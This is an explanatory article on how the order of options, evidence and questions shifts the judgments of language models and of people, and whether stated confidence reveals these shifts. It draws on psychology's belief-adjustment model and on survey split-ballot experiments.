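# How the order of options and evidence changes language model advice, and whether stated confidence shows it

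## What order effects and stated confidence are, and how they are measured

An order effect is a change in a judgment caused only by the order in which options or evidence are presented. Survey researchers have long known of such effects in people, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show them too. They matter for advice because anyone who asks a model for a recommendation has to put the options and facts in some order, and usually sees the answer for only that order. Often the person also asks how confident the model is, hoping it will give a lower number when its recommendation is less reliable.

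In an invented example, someone describes two job offers, A and B, and asks which to accept and how confident the model is. With A first, the model recommends A with 88% confidence. In a fresh conversation, the person pastes in the same two descriptions with B first, and the model recommends B with 86% confidence. Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, found a real reversal of this kind in GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They described a son who builds Lego castles from instructions and a daughter who designs gardens to go with them, and asked which child was smarter. The model chose whichever child came first in the list of choices.

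Both examples concern option order, the sequence in which the alternatives appear. Evidence order is the sequence in which a model receives facts or arguments bearing on a conclusion, such as whether it reads a good review of a surgeon before or after a bad one. Question order is the sequence of separate questions. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that two models gave substantially different probabilities when prompts asked early rather than late how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis. In all three cases, primacy is the extra influence of what comes first, and recency is the extra influence of what comes last.

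### When order should make no difference

Guan and colleagues treat order independence as a requirement for reasoning, which is right only if the sequence itself carries no information. In probability theory, for example, if a hypothesis starts at even odds, and one fact triples the odds and another halves them, the result is 1.5 to 1, or 60%, whichever fact comes first, because multiplication gives the same product in either order. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) calls an ordering "task-preserving" when it leaves everything relevant to the prediction unchanged, and contrasts this with "semantic" order, where position is part of the task.

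Semantic order is common in ordinary life. A list sorted by merit tells the reader that the top entry did best. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* advises against shuffling scales that run from "excellent" to "poor", since the order helps people place their answer (though a survey can reverse the scale for half of the respondents). Later news also replaces earlier news. If one message sets a meeting for three o'clock and the next moves it to four, the reader has to know which came second. Complete immunity to order would therefore be a defect. *When Context Changes* (2026) includes a short proof that when several successive values for the same thing appear in random positions, a reader that ignores sequence picks the current value only by chance, or one time in four if there are four values.

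Some prompts mix a legitimate cue, such as a source's date, with an arbitrary one, such as its position in the prompt. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models had to settle conflicts between older and newer sources, and they generally did better when the newer source also came later in the prompt. In requests for advice, position can itself be informative. People may list their favourite option first, so it would not be wholly unreasonable for a model to give that option extra weight. Experimenters get round this by shuffling the options at random or asking in every order, but the model has no evidence of this unless the prompt includes it.

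### Flips, accuracy spread and position bias

The most direct measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the chosen answer changes when only the order changes. It needs no answer key, but it has to track the content of the answer rather than its label. Ok, Park and Lee (2026) point out in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* that a model that replies "A" under every arrangement of a multiple-choice question has changed its answer each time, because A stands for a different option in each arrangement.

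Accuracy spread is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy when the experimenter moves the correct option from place to place, so measuring it requires questions with a known correct answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. With five solved examples in the prompt, the spread was 56.9 percentage points for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B and 2.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

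Position bias is a consistent tendency to favour whatever is in a given position, such as the first option. It is easy to confuse with flipping. For example, two models might each answer 100 two-option questions in both orders. Model X flips on 40 questions but has no overall position bias, because it takes the first option both times on 20 of them and the second option both times on the other 20. Model Y flips on only 10 questions but does have a position bias, because it takes the first option both times on all 10.

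| Invented model | Flip rate | Answers that pick the first option | Accuracy spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0 points |
| Y | 10% | 110 of 200 (55%) | 10 points |

Model X's answers flip four times as often as Model Y's, but its leans cancel out, so it scores perfectly on both positional measures. Ok and colleagues prove that when every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness of all the answers equals the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness of the answers to flipping questions. This is because answers to a question that never flips are spread evenly over the positions, so only flipping questions can produce a lean. For Model Y, 10% times a 50-point lean gives the 5 points in the table. For Model X, 40% times a lean of zero gives zero.

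Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found a real case close to Model X when they asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to reason before answering MMLU questions. The standard deviation of its accuracy across positions fell from 5.56 points to 0.81. Its flip rate fell only from 55% to 53%, so the standard deviation alone would have made the problem look nearly solved.

### Why testers repeat the same order

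A model can give different answers to the same prompt. Models normally pick each piece of text with some randomness, and setting the "temperature" to zero is meant to remove it but does not always work. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports ten identical re-runs of four LLM judges, which are language models used to judge which of two texts is better. The model version was fixed and the temperature was zero, but verdicts still flipped, at rates from 0.13% for Anthropic's Haiku to between 5% and 10% for its Sonnet 4.5.

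An answer that flips after a swap might have flipped anyway. The two Lego answers from GPT-4o mini cannot rule this out, because they come from only one call per order. Asking twice in the same order as well provides a control, since that disagreement can be compared with the disagreement between orders. Ok and colleagues ran this control on three OpenAI models, again with MMLU questions. Two calls to GPT-6.1 Sol disagreed on 1.7% of questions when the order stayed the same and on 1.6% when it changed, so reordering added no measurable disagreement. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna disagreed clearly more often when the order changed, on 21.0% of questions compared with 16.8%. Luna's flip rate over four orderings was 34%, which would look like a very large order effect without the control. That rate is higher partly because four calls have more chances to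 disagree than two.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. The study randomised which response came first in each trial, so this figure cannot separate random variation from any effect of order. "Flip rate" here means the share of trials outside the majority, but some other papers define the term differently.

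### Three measures that go by the name of confidence

Stated confidence is the certainty a model writes out, in numbers or words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a typical prompt for eliciting it. The model receives the question, the options and its own earlier answer, then picks one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

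A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, it internally assigns a probability, called the token probability, to every possible next token, including the letter of each option. Some systems return these probabilities directly. For example, the decision models in *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) read the question in a single pass and return a probability for each listed option without writing any text.

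Agreement across repeated answers is the share that give the most common recommendation, so a model that recommends A in seven of ten tries has 70% agreement. This measure can miss order effects if every repeat lists the options in the same order. A model that always recommends the first option would then show 100% agreement, but 50% if half of the repeats swapped the order.

These measures can differ widely on the same answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared them on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question. Average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above average token probability and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. A finding about one kind of confidence therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

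Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the weighted average is 9 points, an ECE of 0.09.

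AUROC instead measures how well a score separates two groups. If the groups are right and wrong answers, it is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. The model just described scores about 0.58, not much better than chance.

A low ECE alone is little evidence that a confidence score is useful. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated questions of varying difficulty with an average accuracy of 50%, and an estimator that gave 50% confidence every time. The estimator was perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC was 0.50 because its scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

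### Two ways confidence could track order

"Does confidence reflect the order effect?" has two meanings, and studies answer one or the other.

Confidence could be lower on cases whose answer depends on order. AUROC measures this well if the two groups compared are cases that flip and cases that do not. A simpler method is to sort questions by confidence and count flips at each level. *Maya a1* (2026) does this for a decision model that flipped on 54% of the questions in its least confident third and 8% in its most confident third. An adviser's client needs confidence to be lower on cases that flip, because someone who asks once, in one order, can then use a low number as a warning to ask again.

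Stated confidence could also change when a single case is reordered. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this by putting each MMLU question to a model in four orders, five times per order, and comparing the average stated confidence for each order. These averages would differ slightly by chance even without an order effect, so Xi and colleagues subtract the variance expected from chance alone. The result is a standard deviation across orders. For Qwen3-14B it was only 1.8 points, because the model's stated confidence was near 90% for almost every answer.

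Xia and colleagues argue that confidence should remain stable when an irrelevant change to the prompt leaves the answer the same, and should change when the answer means something different. If a model recommends job A in both orders but its confidence drops from 90% to 70%, the drop is also an order effect.

When the answer flips, the two confidence numbers refer to different claims, so it helps to convert both to the probability of the same claim. In the job example, confidence in the chosen offer fell 2 points, from 88% to 86%, while the implied probability that A is the better job fell 74 points, from 88% to 14%. A study that reports only confidence in the chosen offer would describe this model's confidence as steady.

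Some tests ask for a probability, so one number gives both the model's conclusion and its confidence. If a model is asked how likely it is that a gene drives a cancer, for example, the order effect is the difference between the probabilities it gives when the order of the evidence changes. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses such a test. It places the same item of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items, with identical neutral filler in the other places. A model unaffected by order would report the same probability all four times. Much of the psychology research on evidence order, including the belief-adjustment model, also studies numerical estimates that are revised as evidence arrives.

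### The 50% standard for flipped answers

Suppose exactly one of two options is right, and a model changes its choice when their order is reversed. One of its two answers is then right and the other is wrong, so its average accuracy is 50% in every such case and in any collection of them. If its average stated confidence is higher than 50%, it is too high by the difference. In the job example, the average is 87%, which is 37 points too high. A model that recommends the option it considers more likely to be right will never state less than 50% confidence, so its average confidence can match its accuracy only if it states 50% both times.

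The argument holds whatever caused the flip, including random variation. It also doesn't need an answer key, which makes it useful for advice, where often nobody knows the right answer. But it assumes that a right answer exists. If the two jobs are equally good, both claims that one is better are false, and even 50% is too high.

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident on the questions where its answer depends on the order of the options. For example, a model might answer 100 two-option questions in both orders, changing its answer on 20 and keeping it on the other 80, of which it gets 76 right. Its accuracy over all 200 answers is 86%. If it states 86% confidence every time, its ECE is zero, but on the 20 questions where it changes its answer it is right only half the time, so its confidence is 36 points too high. The model sees only one order each time it answers,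 but the user still can't tell from its stated confidence which 20 recommendations would change if the options were swapped.

With more than two options, a model whose answer flips between two orders is right at most 50% of the time on that question, rather than exactly 50%, because both answers can be wrong. If the tester rotates four options through all four positions, a question on which the answer flips produces at least one wrong answer in four, so accuracy on it is at most 75% and may be zero. Ok and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that a model with 95% accuracy over the four rotations can flip on at most 20% of questions. Accuracy on unstable questions can be well below the maximum. Xi and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B was right 42% of the time on the MMLU questions where its majority answer changed with the order.

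## Belief-adjustment theory and experiments on people

Psychologists recorded order effects in people for decades before anyone tested a language model for them. In 1946 Solomon Asch found a primacy effect, in which earlier information has more influence than later information, when he read students a list of an unnamed person's traits. One group heard that the person was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and another heard the same words in reverse. Students who heard the good traits first mostly described an able person with some faults. Those who heard the bad traits first tended to describe someone whose faults got in the way of their abilities.

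Norman Miller and Donald Campbell produced both primacy and recency in a single experiment in 1959. Their participants received the two sides of a damages suit, each in one block. When the blocks were a week apart and the researchers measured opinions right after the second, the second side had the advantage. When the blocks came back to back and the researchers measured opinions a week later, the first side had the advantage. Miller and Campbell attributed this to forgetting. They reasoned that after a week's gap the first case has faded while the second is fresh, but two cases heard together fade together, so the second loses its advantage. Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000) question this account in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, because other researchers who compared memory and belief directly found that people's beliefs were largely independent of which evidence they could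 recall.

### The belief-adjustment model

By the early 1990s experimenters had found primacy, recency and sometimes no order effect at all. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out to explain when each occurs in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). Their belief-adjustment model describes a person who holds a current belief and moves it up or down as each item of evidence arrives:

S_k = S_(k-1) + w_k[s(x_k) − R]

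- S_k is the strength of belief in a hypothesis after k items of evidence, from 0 to 1.
- S_(k-1) is the belief just before item k, which serves as the anchor. S_0 is the belief before any evidence.
- x_k is item k itself, and s(x_k) is the person's own rating of it.
- R is the reference point with which the person compares that rating.
- w_k is the adjustment weight, between 0 and 1, which sets how far the belief moves.

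The reference point, R, depends on how the person reads the evidence. In evaluation mode, each item counts for or against the hypothesis, so ratings run from −1 to +1 and R is zero. For example, a fingerprint match counts towards guilt whatever the juror already thinks. In estimation mode, each item is a reading on the same 0-to-1 scale as the belief, and R is the current belief. A new score of 0.6 would raise a manager's estimate of a worker's ability if the current estimate were 0.5, and lower it if the current estimate were 0.7.

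The weight follows a contrast rule:

w_k = α × S_(k-1), if s(x_k) is at or below R

w_k = β × (1 − S_(k-1)), if s(x_k) is above R

Here α and β, both between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. Bad news lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and good news raises a strong belief less than a weak one. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes this as a contrast or surprise effect.

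Suppose someone in evaluation mode starts with a belief of 0.5, has full sensitivity to both kinds of evidence (α = β = 1), and receives one item rated +0.6 and one rated −0.6. If the positive item comes first, its weight is 0.5, so belief rises by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, to 0.8. The negative item then has a weight of 0.8, so belief falls by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, to 0.32. In the reverse order, belief first falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68.

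Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, gives a different result. It multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. With ratios of 4 and 1/4, even odds become 4 to 1 or 1 to 4, depending on which ratio is applied first, and then return to even.

| Order | Belief-adjustment model | Bayes' rule |
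|---|---|---|
| Positive item first | 0.5, 0.8, 0.32 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 |
| Negative item first | 0.5, 0.2, 0.68 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 |

The first step is the same under both rules, but in the second the contrast rule moves belief by 48 points and Bayes' rule moves it by 30.

In the belief-adjustment column, the person ends up doubting the hypothesis in one order and favouring it in the other. Both final beliefs are 0.18 from the midpoint, so the person is 68% confident in each conclusion. As in the job example, that confidence doesn't show that the order mattered.

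That symmetry depends on the numbers chosen. If the same person were only half as sensitive to positive evidence (β = 0.5), the two orders would end at 0.26 and 0.44. The person would reject the hypothesis both times, but with 74% confidence in one order and 56% in the other. Algebra shows that, whatever the starting belief, the gap between the two final beliefs is α × β × p × n, where p and n are the strengths of the positive and negative items.

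Order makes no difference in evaluation mode when the evidence is consistent, meaning all positive or all negative. Each positive item of strength p multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by (1 − βp), and those factors give the same product in any order. In estimation mode, order can matter even for consistent evidence. With full sensitivity and a starting belief of 0.5, scores of 0.6 and then 0.9 lead to 0.71, while 0.9 and then 0.6 lead to 0.63, because after the 0.9 the belief is already above 0.6, so the second score lowers it.

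### When the theory predicts primacy and when recency

These calculations assume step-by-step processing, in which the person updates after every item. Someone who has to give only one judgment, after all the evidence, could instead make a single adjustment:

S_k = S_0 + w_k[s(x_1, …, x_k) − R]

The term s(x_1, …, x_k) is one overall rating of the evidence. If the person had no opinion beforehand, the first item supplies the anchor and the rest go into a single adjustment, which gives the first item extra influence. Hogarth and Einhorn called this end-of-sequence processing and expected it only in simple tasks, with short items on familiar subjects. They thought that people in complex tasks find it too hard to hold everything in mind, so they update as they go even when asked for a judgment only at the end.

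Length matters too. Hogarth and Einhorn treated 2 to 12 items as a short series and 17 or more as a long one. Over a long series they expected people to become less sensitive to each new item, which favours the early ones. For evaluation mode, the predictions are:

| Series and evidence | Simple task, one final judgment | Simple task, judgment after each item | Complex task, one final judgment | Complex task, judgment after each item |
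|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, mixed | Primacy | Recency | Recency | Recency |
| Short, consistent | Primacy | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Long, either kind | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

### Recency in step-by-step judgments

The prediction that people show recency when they judge mixed evidence step by step has held up well, including among professionals. For *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998) sent a short written case to 400 randomly chosen family physicians and received 315 usable replies. The patient was a young woman with painful urination. Her history and physical examination pointed to a urinary tract infection, but her laboratory results did not. One group read the history and examination first, and the other read them last. Both groups estimated the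 probability of infection after each piece of information.

After learning only the patient's complaint, the two groups gave nearly the same average probability of infection, 67.4% and 67.8%. Both groups then read the same findings in different orders. By the end, physicians who had read the supportive findings first put the probability at 50.9% on average, and those who had read them last put it at 59.1%.

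Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, found a larger gap in a legal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother wrongly convicted of killing her two infant sons. Participants read four items of evidence from the prosecution and four from the defence. Among the 81 who gave a judgment after every item, the average final estimate of the probability of guilt was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. The order also affected how many of them chose a guilty verdict.

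Both studies suggest that order changes how people rate the evidence. Bergus and colleagues calculated the likelihood ratios implied by the physicians' answers and found that the history and examination carried less weight for those who read them first. Qiao and Lagnado asked participants how likely each item would be if the defendant were guilty and if not, then applied Bayes' rule to those answers. The results were close to the participants' step-by-step judgments. If people update almost correctly on their own ratings and still finish 19 points apart, much of the order effect must come from the ratings. In the belief-adjustment model, the effect comes from the weights instead, and an item's rating in evaluation mode is fixed.

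### One final judgment, and the problem of complexity

The predictions for a single final judgment have a more mixed record. *Number Averaging Behavior* (1970) supports the predictions for simple tasks. It describes experiments on lists of traits in which primacy generally appeared only when people gave one final rating, while rating the person after every word produced recency. But having to pronounce each word or recall the list also produced recency, and neither requires a running judgment. This fits a simpler explanation of primacy, in which people pay less attention as a list goes on unless the task keeps them attentive.

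Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, found recency in both more and less experienced physicians, whether they gave one final probability or a series of them. They treat this as evidence against Hogarth and Einhorn's theory, which they interpret as predicting primacy for a single final judgment. But Hogarth and Einhorn predict primacy only for simple tasks. They predict recency for complex ones, so the result fits their theory if a clinical case is complex.

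Qiao and Lagnado class their criminal case as complex, so the theory predicts recency even without item-by-item judgments. Yet the 78 participants who read each side's evidence as a block, with one judgment after each block, showed no significant order effect. Qiao and Lagnado acknowledge that the case may not have been complex enough to make people change their approach. The theory is hard to refute unless researchers decide what counts as complex before they collect the data, because otherwise they can explain either result by reclassifying the task.

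Qiao and Lagnado prefer to explain their results with Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, in which jurors organize the evidence into a causal story and choose the verdict that matches it. The finished story depends on how the facts fit together, so which side spoke first should matter little. The story model also explains an order effect that the belief-adjustment equation has no term for. Pennington and Hastie found that jurors' decisions changed when evidence was presented in the order of the events rather than grouped by legal issue, presumably because event order makes a story easier to build.

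In a second study, Qiao and Lagnado had 93 people judge the first side's evidence item by item and the second side's all at once. The final probabilities of guilt were 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last, but the difference was not statistically significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency comes from processing the latest evidence one item at a time. The study was too small to establish that firmly, since a 5-point gap with that much variation is compatible with a true recency effect of up to about 15 points.

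The order of evidence can affect the story people build from it. *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* (2009) describes how people who have formed an early preference tend to distort later information to fit it, even when that information clearly favours the alternative. This would produce primacy even if people forgot nothing and stayed attentive throughout. If strong evidence changes their preference, they go on to distort information in favour of the new one.

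### Base-rate neglect and recent sequential experiments

*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed the recency effect that the theory predicts for mixed evidence. The effect was larger when the conflicting items differed more in strength, also as predicted, and it persisted after training meant to help people understand the task. Consistent evidence would be a stricter test, because the theory predicts no order effect for step-by-step judgments in evaluation mode. The theory could explain an order effect there only if people had switched to estimation mode.

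Base-rate neglect, by contrast, predicts an order effect for consistent evidence too. The term usually refers to ignoring how common something is, as when a doctor overreacts to a positive test for a rare disease. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, apply it to every update in a sequence, on the assumption that people give too little weight to whatever they believed a moment ago:

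log odds after = ω1 × log odds before + ω2 × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. If ω1 is below 1, every update shrinks the contribution of all earlier evidence. At 0.88, a value that Ashinoff and colleagues use in simulations, the first of eight equally strong items has only 41% of the influence of the last. With the same ω1, ω2 at 1, and the likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 from the earlier example, the final belief would be 46% if the positive item came first and 54% if it came last. When two items both support the hypothesis, ending on the stronger one produces a higher belief, and the difference grows with the gap in strength.

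Ashinoff and colleagues tested this by telling participants that a hidden box held mostly blue or mostly green beads, in a ratio of 90 to 10, 60 to 40 or 51 to 49. Participants saw eight beads drawn one at a time and estimated after each draw which box it was. The sequences came in pairs, with the same beads in opposite orders. In two online studies, the first with 151 participants, recent beads had more influence, as did beads that contradicted the person's current belief. Every bead stayed on the screen after its draw, so participants could not have forgotten the evidence. Ashinoff and colleagues suggest that people have a noisy sense of their earlier beliefs, which would make it reasonable to discount those beliefs somewhat.

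Average results like these can hide large differences between people. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) had participants work out which of two states was true from four signals, reporting a probability after each. Some sequences contained three signals for one state and a single conflicting signal, whose position varied. The order affected only a quarter to a third of participants, but their belief in the better-supported state was 25 to 57 points lower when the conflicting signal came last, mostly because some of them switched to the other state. When the conflicting signal came earlier, its exact position made almost no difference, whereas steady discounting of older evidence would produce a gradual change.

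In both the step-by-step equation and base-rate neglect, a person's new belief depends only on their current belief and the new item. Sarnoff also tested this assumption, using a separate task in which the same participants were told a starting probability and then given one signal. If the assumption holds, an order-dependent participant who has reached 80% after three signals should react to a fourth just as they would if told to start at 80%. But these participants' beliefs after a final conflicting signal were 12 points lower in the sequence than in the single-signal task. The other participants also departed from this assumption, mostly by reaching more extreme beliefs in sequences. Sarnoff finds signs that people respond to the accumulated set of signals, perhaps by keeping count, which neither equation represents.

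Some researchers model order effects with quantum probability instead of the ordinary rules of probability. *An ACT-R Model of Order Effects* cites work from 2011 in which such a model fitted sequential judgments better than several competitors. These models use the mathematics of measurement in quantum physics, where the order of two measurements can change the result. Researchers also apply them to the order of survey questions, such as whether a pollster asks about Bill Clinton before or after Al Gore. The models describe the pattern of judgments and do not require quantum processes in the brain.

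### What people know about their own order effects

The best-known evidence on whether people notice that order has influenced them comes from a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it could have played a part. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their judgments and offer a plausible reason instead.

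Critics have disputed that conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the researchers could see the effect only by comparing many people, while each shopper knew only their own choice. A quarter of shoppers would have picked the rightmost pair even if position had no influence, so some of those who denied its influence were probably right. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report accurately on what they are currently attending to, but tend to guess when asked about causes afterwards. Ben Newell and David Shanks added in 2014 that position may have been only an indirect cause. A shopper who works from left to right, comparing each pair with the best so far, might truthfully say that the last pair seemed better made.

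These objections weaken the claim that people are unaware of their own reasoning. They do less to reassure anyone relying on the choice, because even a shopper who gives an honest reason doesn't warn that a different arrangement would have changed the choice.

Nisbett and Wilson asked for reasons rather than confidence, and most experiments on evidence order collect only a probability. Wang and colleagues offer the most direct argument that confidence and order effects are linked. In their experiment, 140 students played a naval officer deciding whether an approaching aircraft was friendly, using its route and its response to a radio warning. Before training, they rated the chance that it was friendly at 41.9 out of 100 when the favourable cue came first and 50.8 when it came last. The gap remained after 36 training trials with feedback but had disappeared after 108. In an earlier experiment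 with the same simulator, Zhang, Johnson and Wang's *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* (1996), recency survived 50 trials, which is consistent with the effect disappearing somewhere between 36 and 108.

Wang and colleagues argue that confidence explains the change, because people with little experience are unsure of their beliefs and overreact to the next piece of evidence. If so, low confidence would be a useful sign that a judgment depends on order. But they inferred confidence from the amount of training and never asked the students to rate it. Training also taught the students how reliable each cue was, which could by itself have stopped them from overreacting.

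The distortion account suggests a less helpful pattern, in which people reinterpret later evidence to suit whichever option is ahead and could end up confident in either order. Sarnoff's results show at least that people can be confident in the wrong state. In the baseline versions of that task, when three signals favoured one state and one favoured the other, the state with three signals was 69% or 94% likely, depending on the strength of the signals but not their order. Participants who switched sides after a final conflicting signal were therefore reporting more than 50% confidence in a state whose true probability was 31% or 6%.

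## Survey experiments on people and on models

The answer to a survey question can depend on which question came just before it. Pollsters measure this effect with a split-ballot experiment, in which they divide a sample at random into two halves and ask each half the same questions in a different order. Because the split is random, any difference in answers larger than chance would explain must come from the order.

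In September 1997, Gallup asked about 1,000 Americans whether President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Kang (2026) gives the results in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*. Half the respondents were asked about Clinton first, and 50% of them called him honest and 60% then said the same of Gore. The other half were asked about Gore first, and 68% of them called him honest and 57% then said the same of Clinton. Coming second raised Clinton's rating by 7 points and lowered Gore's by 8, so the gap between them was 18 points when each man came first and 3 points when each came second. With about 500 people in each half, chance would produce a difference of more than 6 points only about one time in twenty.

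The 7 points are a net figure, like position bias in models. The order could have turned 10% of people towards Clinton and 3% away. Pollsters can't find out how many answers changed by asking the same people again in the other order, because people remember what they said.

### Question order in opinion polls

Gallup researcher David Moore published the Clinton and Gore experiment and three similar ones in 2002. Moreira and Wichert (2017) collect the figures in *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?*

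| Opinion | Share when asked first | Share when asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton is honest | 50% | 57% |
| Al Gore is honest | 68% | 60% |
| Newt Gingrich is honest | 41% | 33% |
| Bob Dole is honest | 60% | 64% |
| Many or almost all white people dislike black people | 41% | 53% |
| Many or almost all black people dislike white people | 46% | 56% |
| Pete Rose should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 64% | 52% |
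| Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible | 45% | 33% |

Ratings of Clinton and Gore moved closer together, while those of Gingrich and Dole, two Republican leaders, moved further apart. When the question came second, both ratings of racial hostility rose and support for both baseball players fell. Question order therefore has no fixed direction like primacy or recency, and its effect depends on how people relate the two subjects.

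Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described several such relations in a 1981 book on survey questions. In one of their experiments, 55% of Americans would let Communist reporters work in the United States when asked that question first, compared with 75% when first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. People apparently felt bound to grant the other side a right they had just claimed for their own. A 1948 experiment with the same questions had found a larger gap, 37% against 73%.

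Schuman and Presser also found that support for legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children was 61% when this was asked first, but 48% when it followed a question about a serious defect in the baby. CBS News likewise reports that people who have already allowed abortion in specific circumstances are less willing to approve of it in general. One explanation is that they take the second question to cover whatever the first left out. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes a telephone survey in Oregon and Idaho in which answers about the state economy changed if a question about the local economy came first, possibly for a similar reason.

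An earlier question can also bring a consideration to mind. In a December 2008 poll cited in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 88% of people who had just rated George W. Bush's performance as president were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not.

Some of these shifts may be reasonable, because if the first question changes what people take the second one to mean, they are answering a different question. The Communist reporter result is harder to defend as a measurement of opinion, since the wording is the same and 20% of the public seems to hold whichever view the questionnaire prompts.

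Schuman and Presser warned that order effects can be very large but are hard to predict. These effects can also be absent where researchers expect them. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, and found no evidence that the order of the questions mattered.

### The order of the answers

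Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin studied option order in 1987, using a survey in which people looked at a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and picked the three most important. A random part of the sample received the list in reverse order, and people tended to favour whichever qualities were near the top.

Krosnick's explanation is "satisficing", or settling for an acceptable answer rather than working out the best one. Someone reading a list starts at the top and may stop at the first option that seems good enough. Someone listening to an interviewer has little time to consider the early options and remembers the last one best when replying. The theory predicts primacy on paper and recency over the telephone.

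Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) tested the telephone half of that prediction in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, which analysed 548 Gallup telephone experiments on questions with two possible answers. The order effects were mostly recency effects. They were most common when the question or its options were hard to understand, and hard questions affected the least educated respondents most. This fits the idea that people rely on position when a question takes too much effort to answer.

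### The QQ equality

In the Clinton and Gore data, the share of people who called one man honest and the other not was almost the same in both orders (0.221 and 0.225), although the individual ratings moved by 7 and 8 points. The "QQ equality" (quantum question equality) is the prediction that the chance of a person's two answers disagreeing is the same in both orders. Ordinary probability theory does not require this, because the two orders were different interviews given to different halves of the sample.

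Zheng Wang, Tyler Solloway, Richard Shiffrin and Jerome Busemeyer reported in 2014 that the equality held closely across 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys. The prediction came from a quantum probability model and had no adjustable parameters, so they could not have tuned it to fit the data.

In the simplest version of that model, a person's opinion is represented by an arrow on a flat surface. Each question has its own pair of perpendicular axes, one for yes and one for no, and the Gore axes are rotated relative to the Clinton axes. Answering a question moves the arrow onto one of that question's axes, and the next answer depends on the arrow's new position. The chance that the second answer differs from the first depends only on the angle between the two pairs of axes. That angle is the same whichever question comes first, so the disagreement rate is the same in either order.

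This simplest version can't fit the Gallup poll. If half of the respondents say yes to Clinton and everyone has the same chance of switching, the switches in each direction cancel out and half should say yes to Gore, but 60% did. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, derived a related test and found that the simplest models failed it in the vast majority of cases. This test doesn't rule out more complex quantum models, which still predict the QQ equality.

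But a much more ordinary process also produces the equality. Suppose each person has a 55% chance of repeating their first answer, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come first. Only people who do not repeat can give two different answers. Based on the Gallup ratings, the probability that one of them says yes to Clinton and no to Gore is 0.50 × 0.32 = 0.16, and the probability of no to Clinton and yes to Gore is 0.50 × 0.68 = 0.34. Multiplying the total, 0.50, by the 45% chance of not repeating gives a disagreement rate of 0.225. The calculation uses the same numbers in either order, so the equality holds exactly, as Kang proves for any pair of ratings and any rate of repetition.

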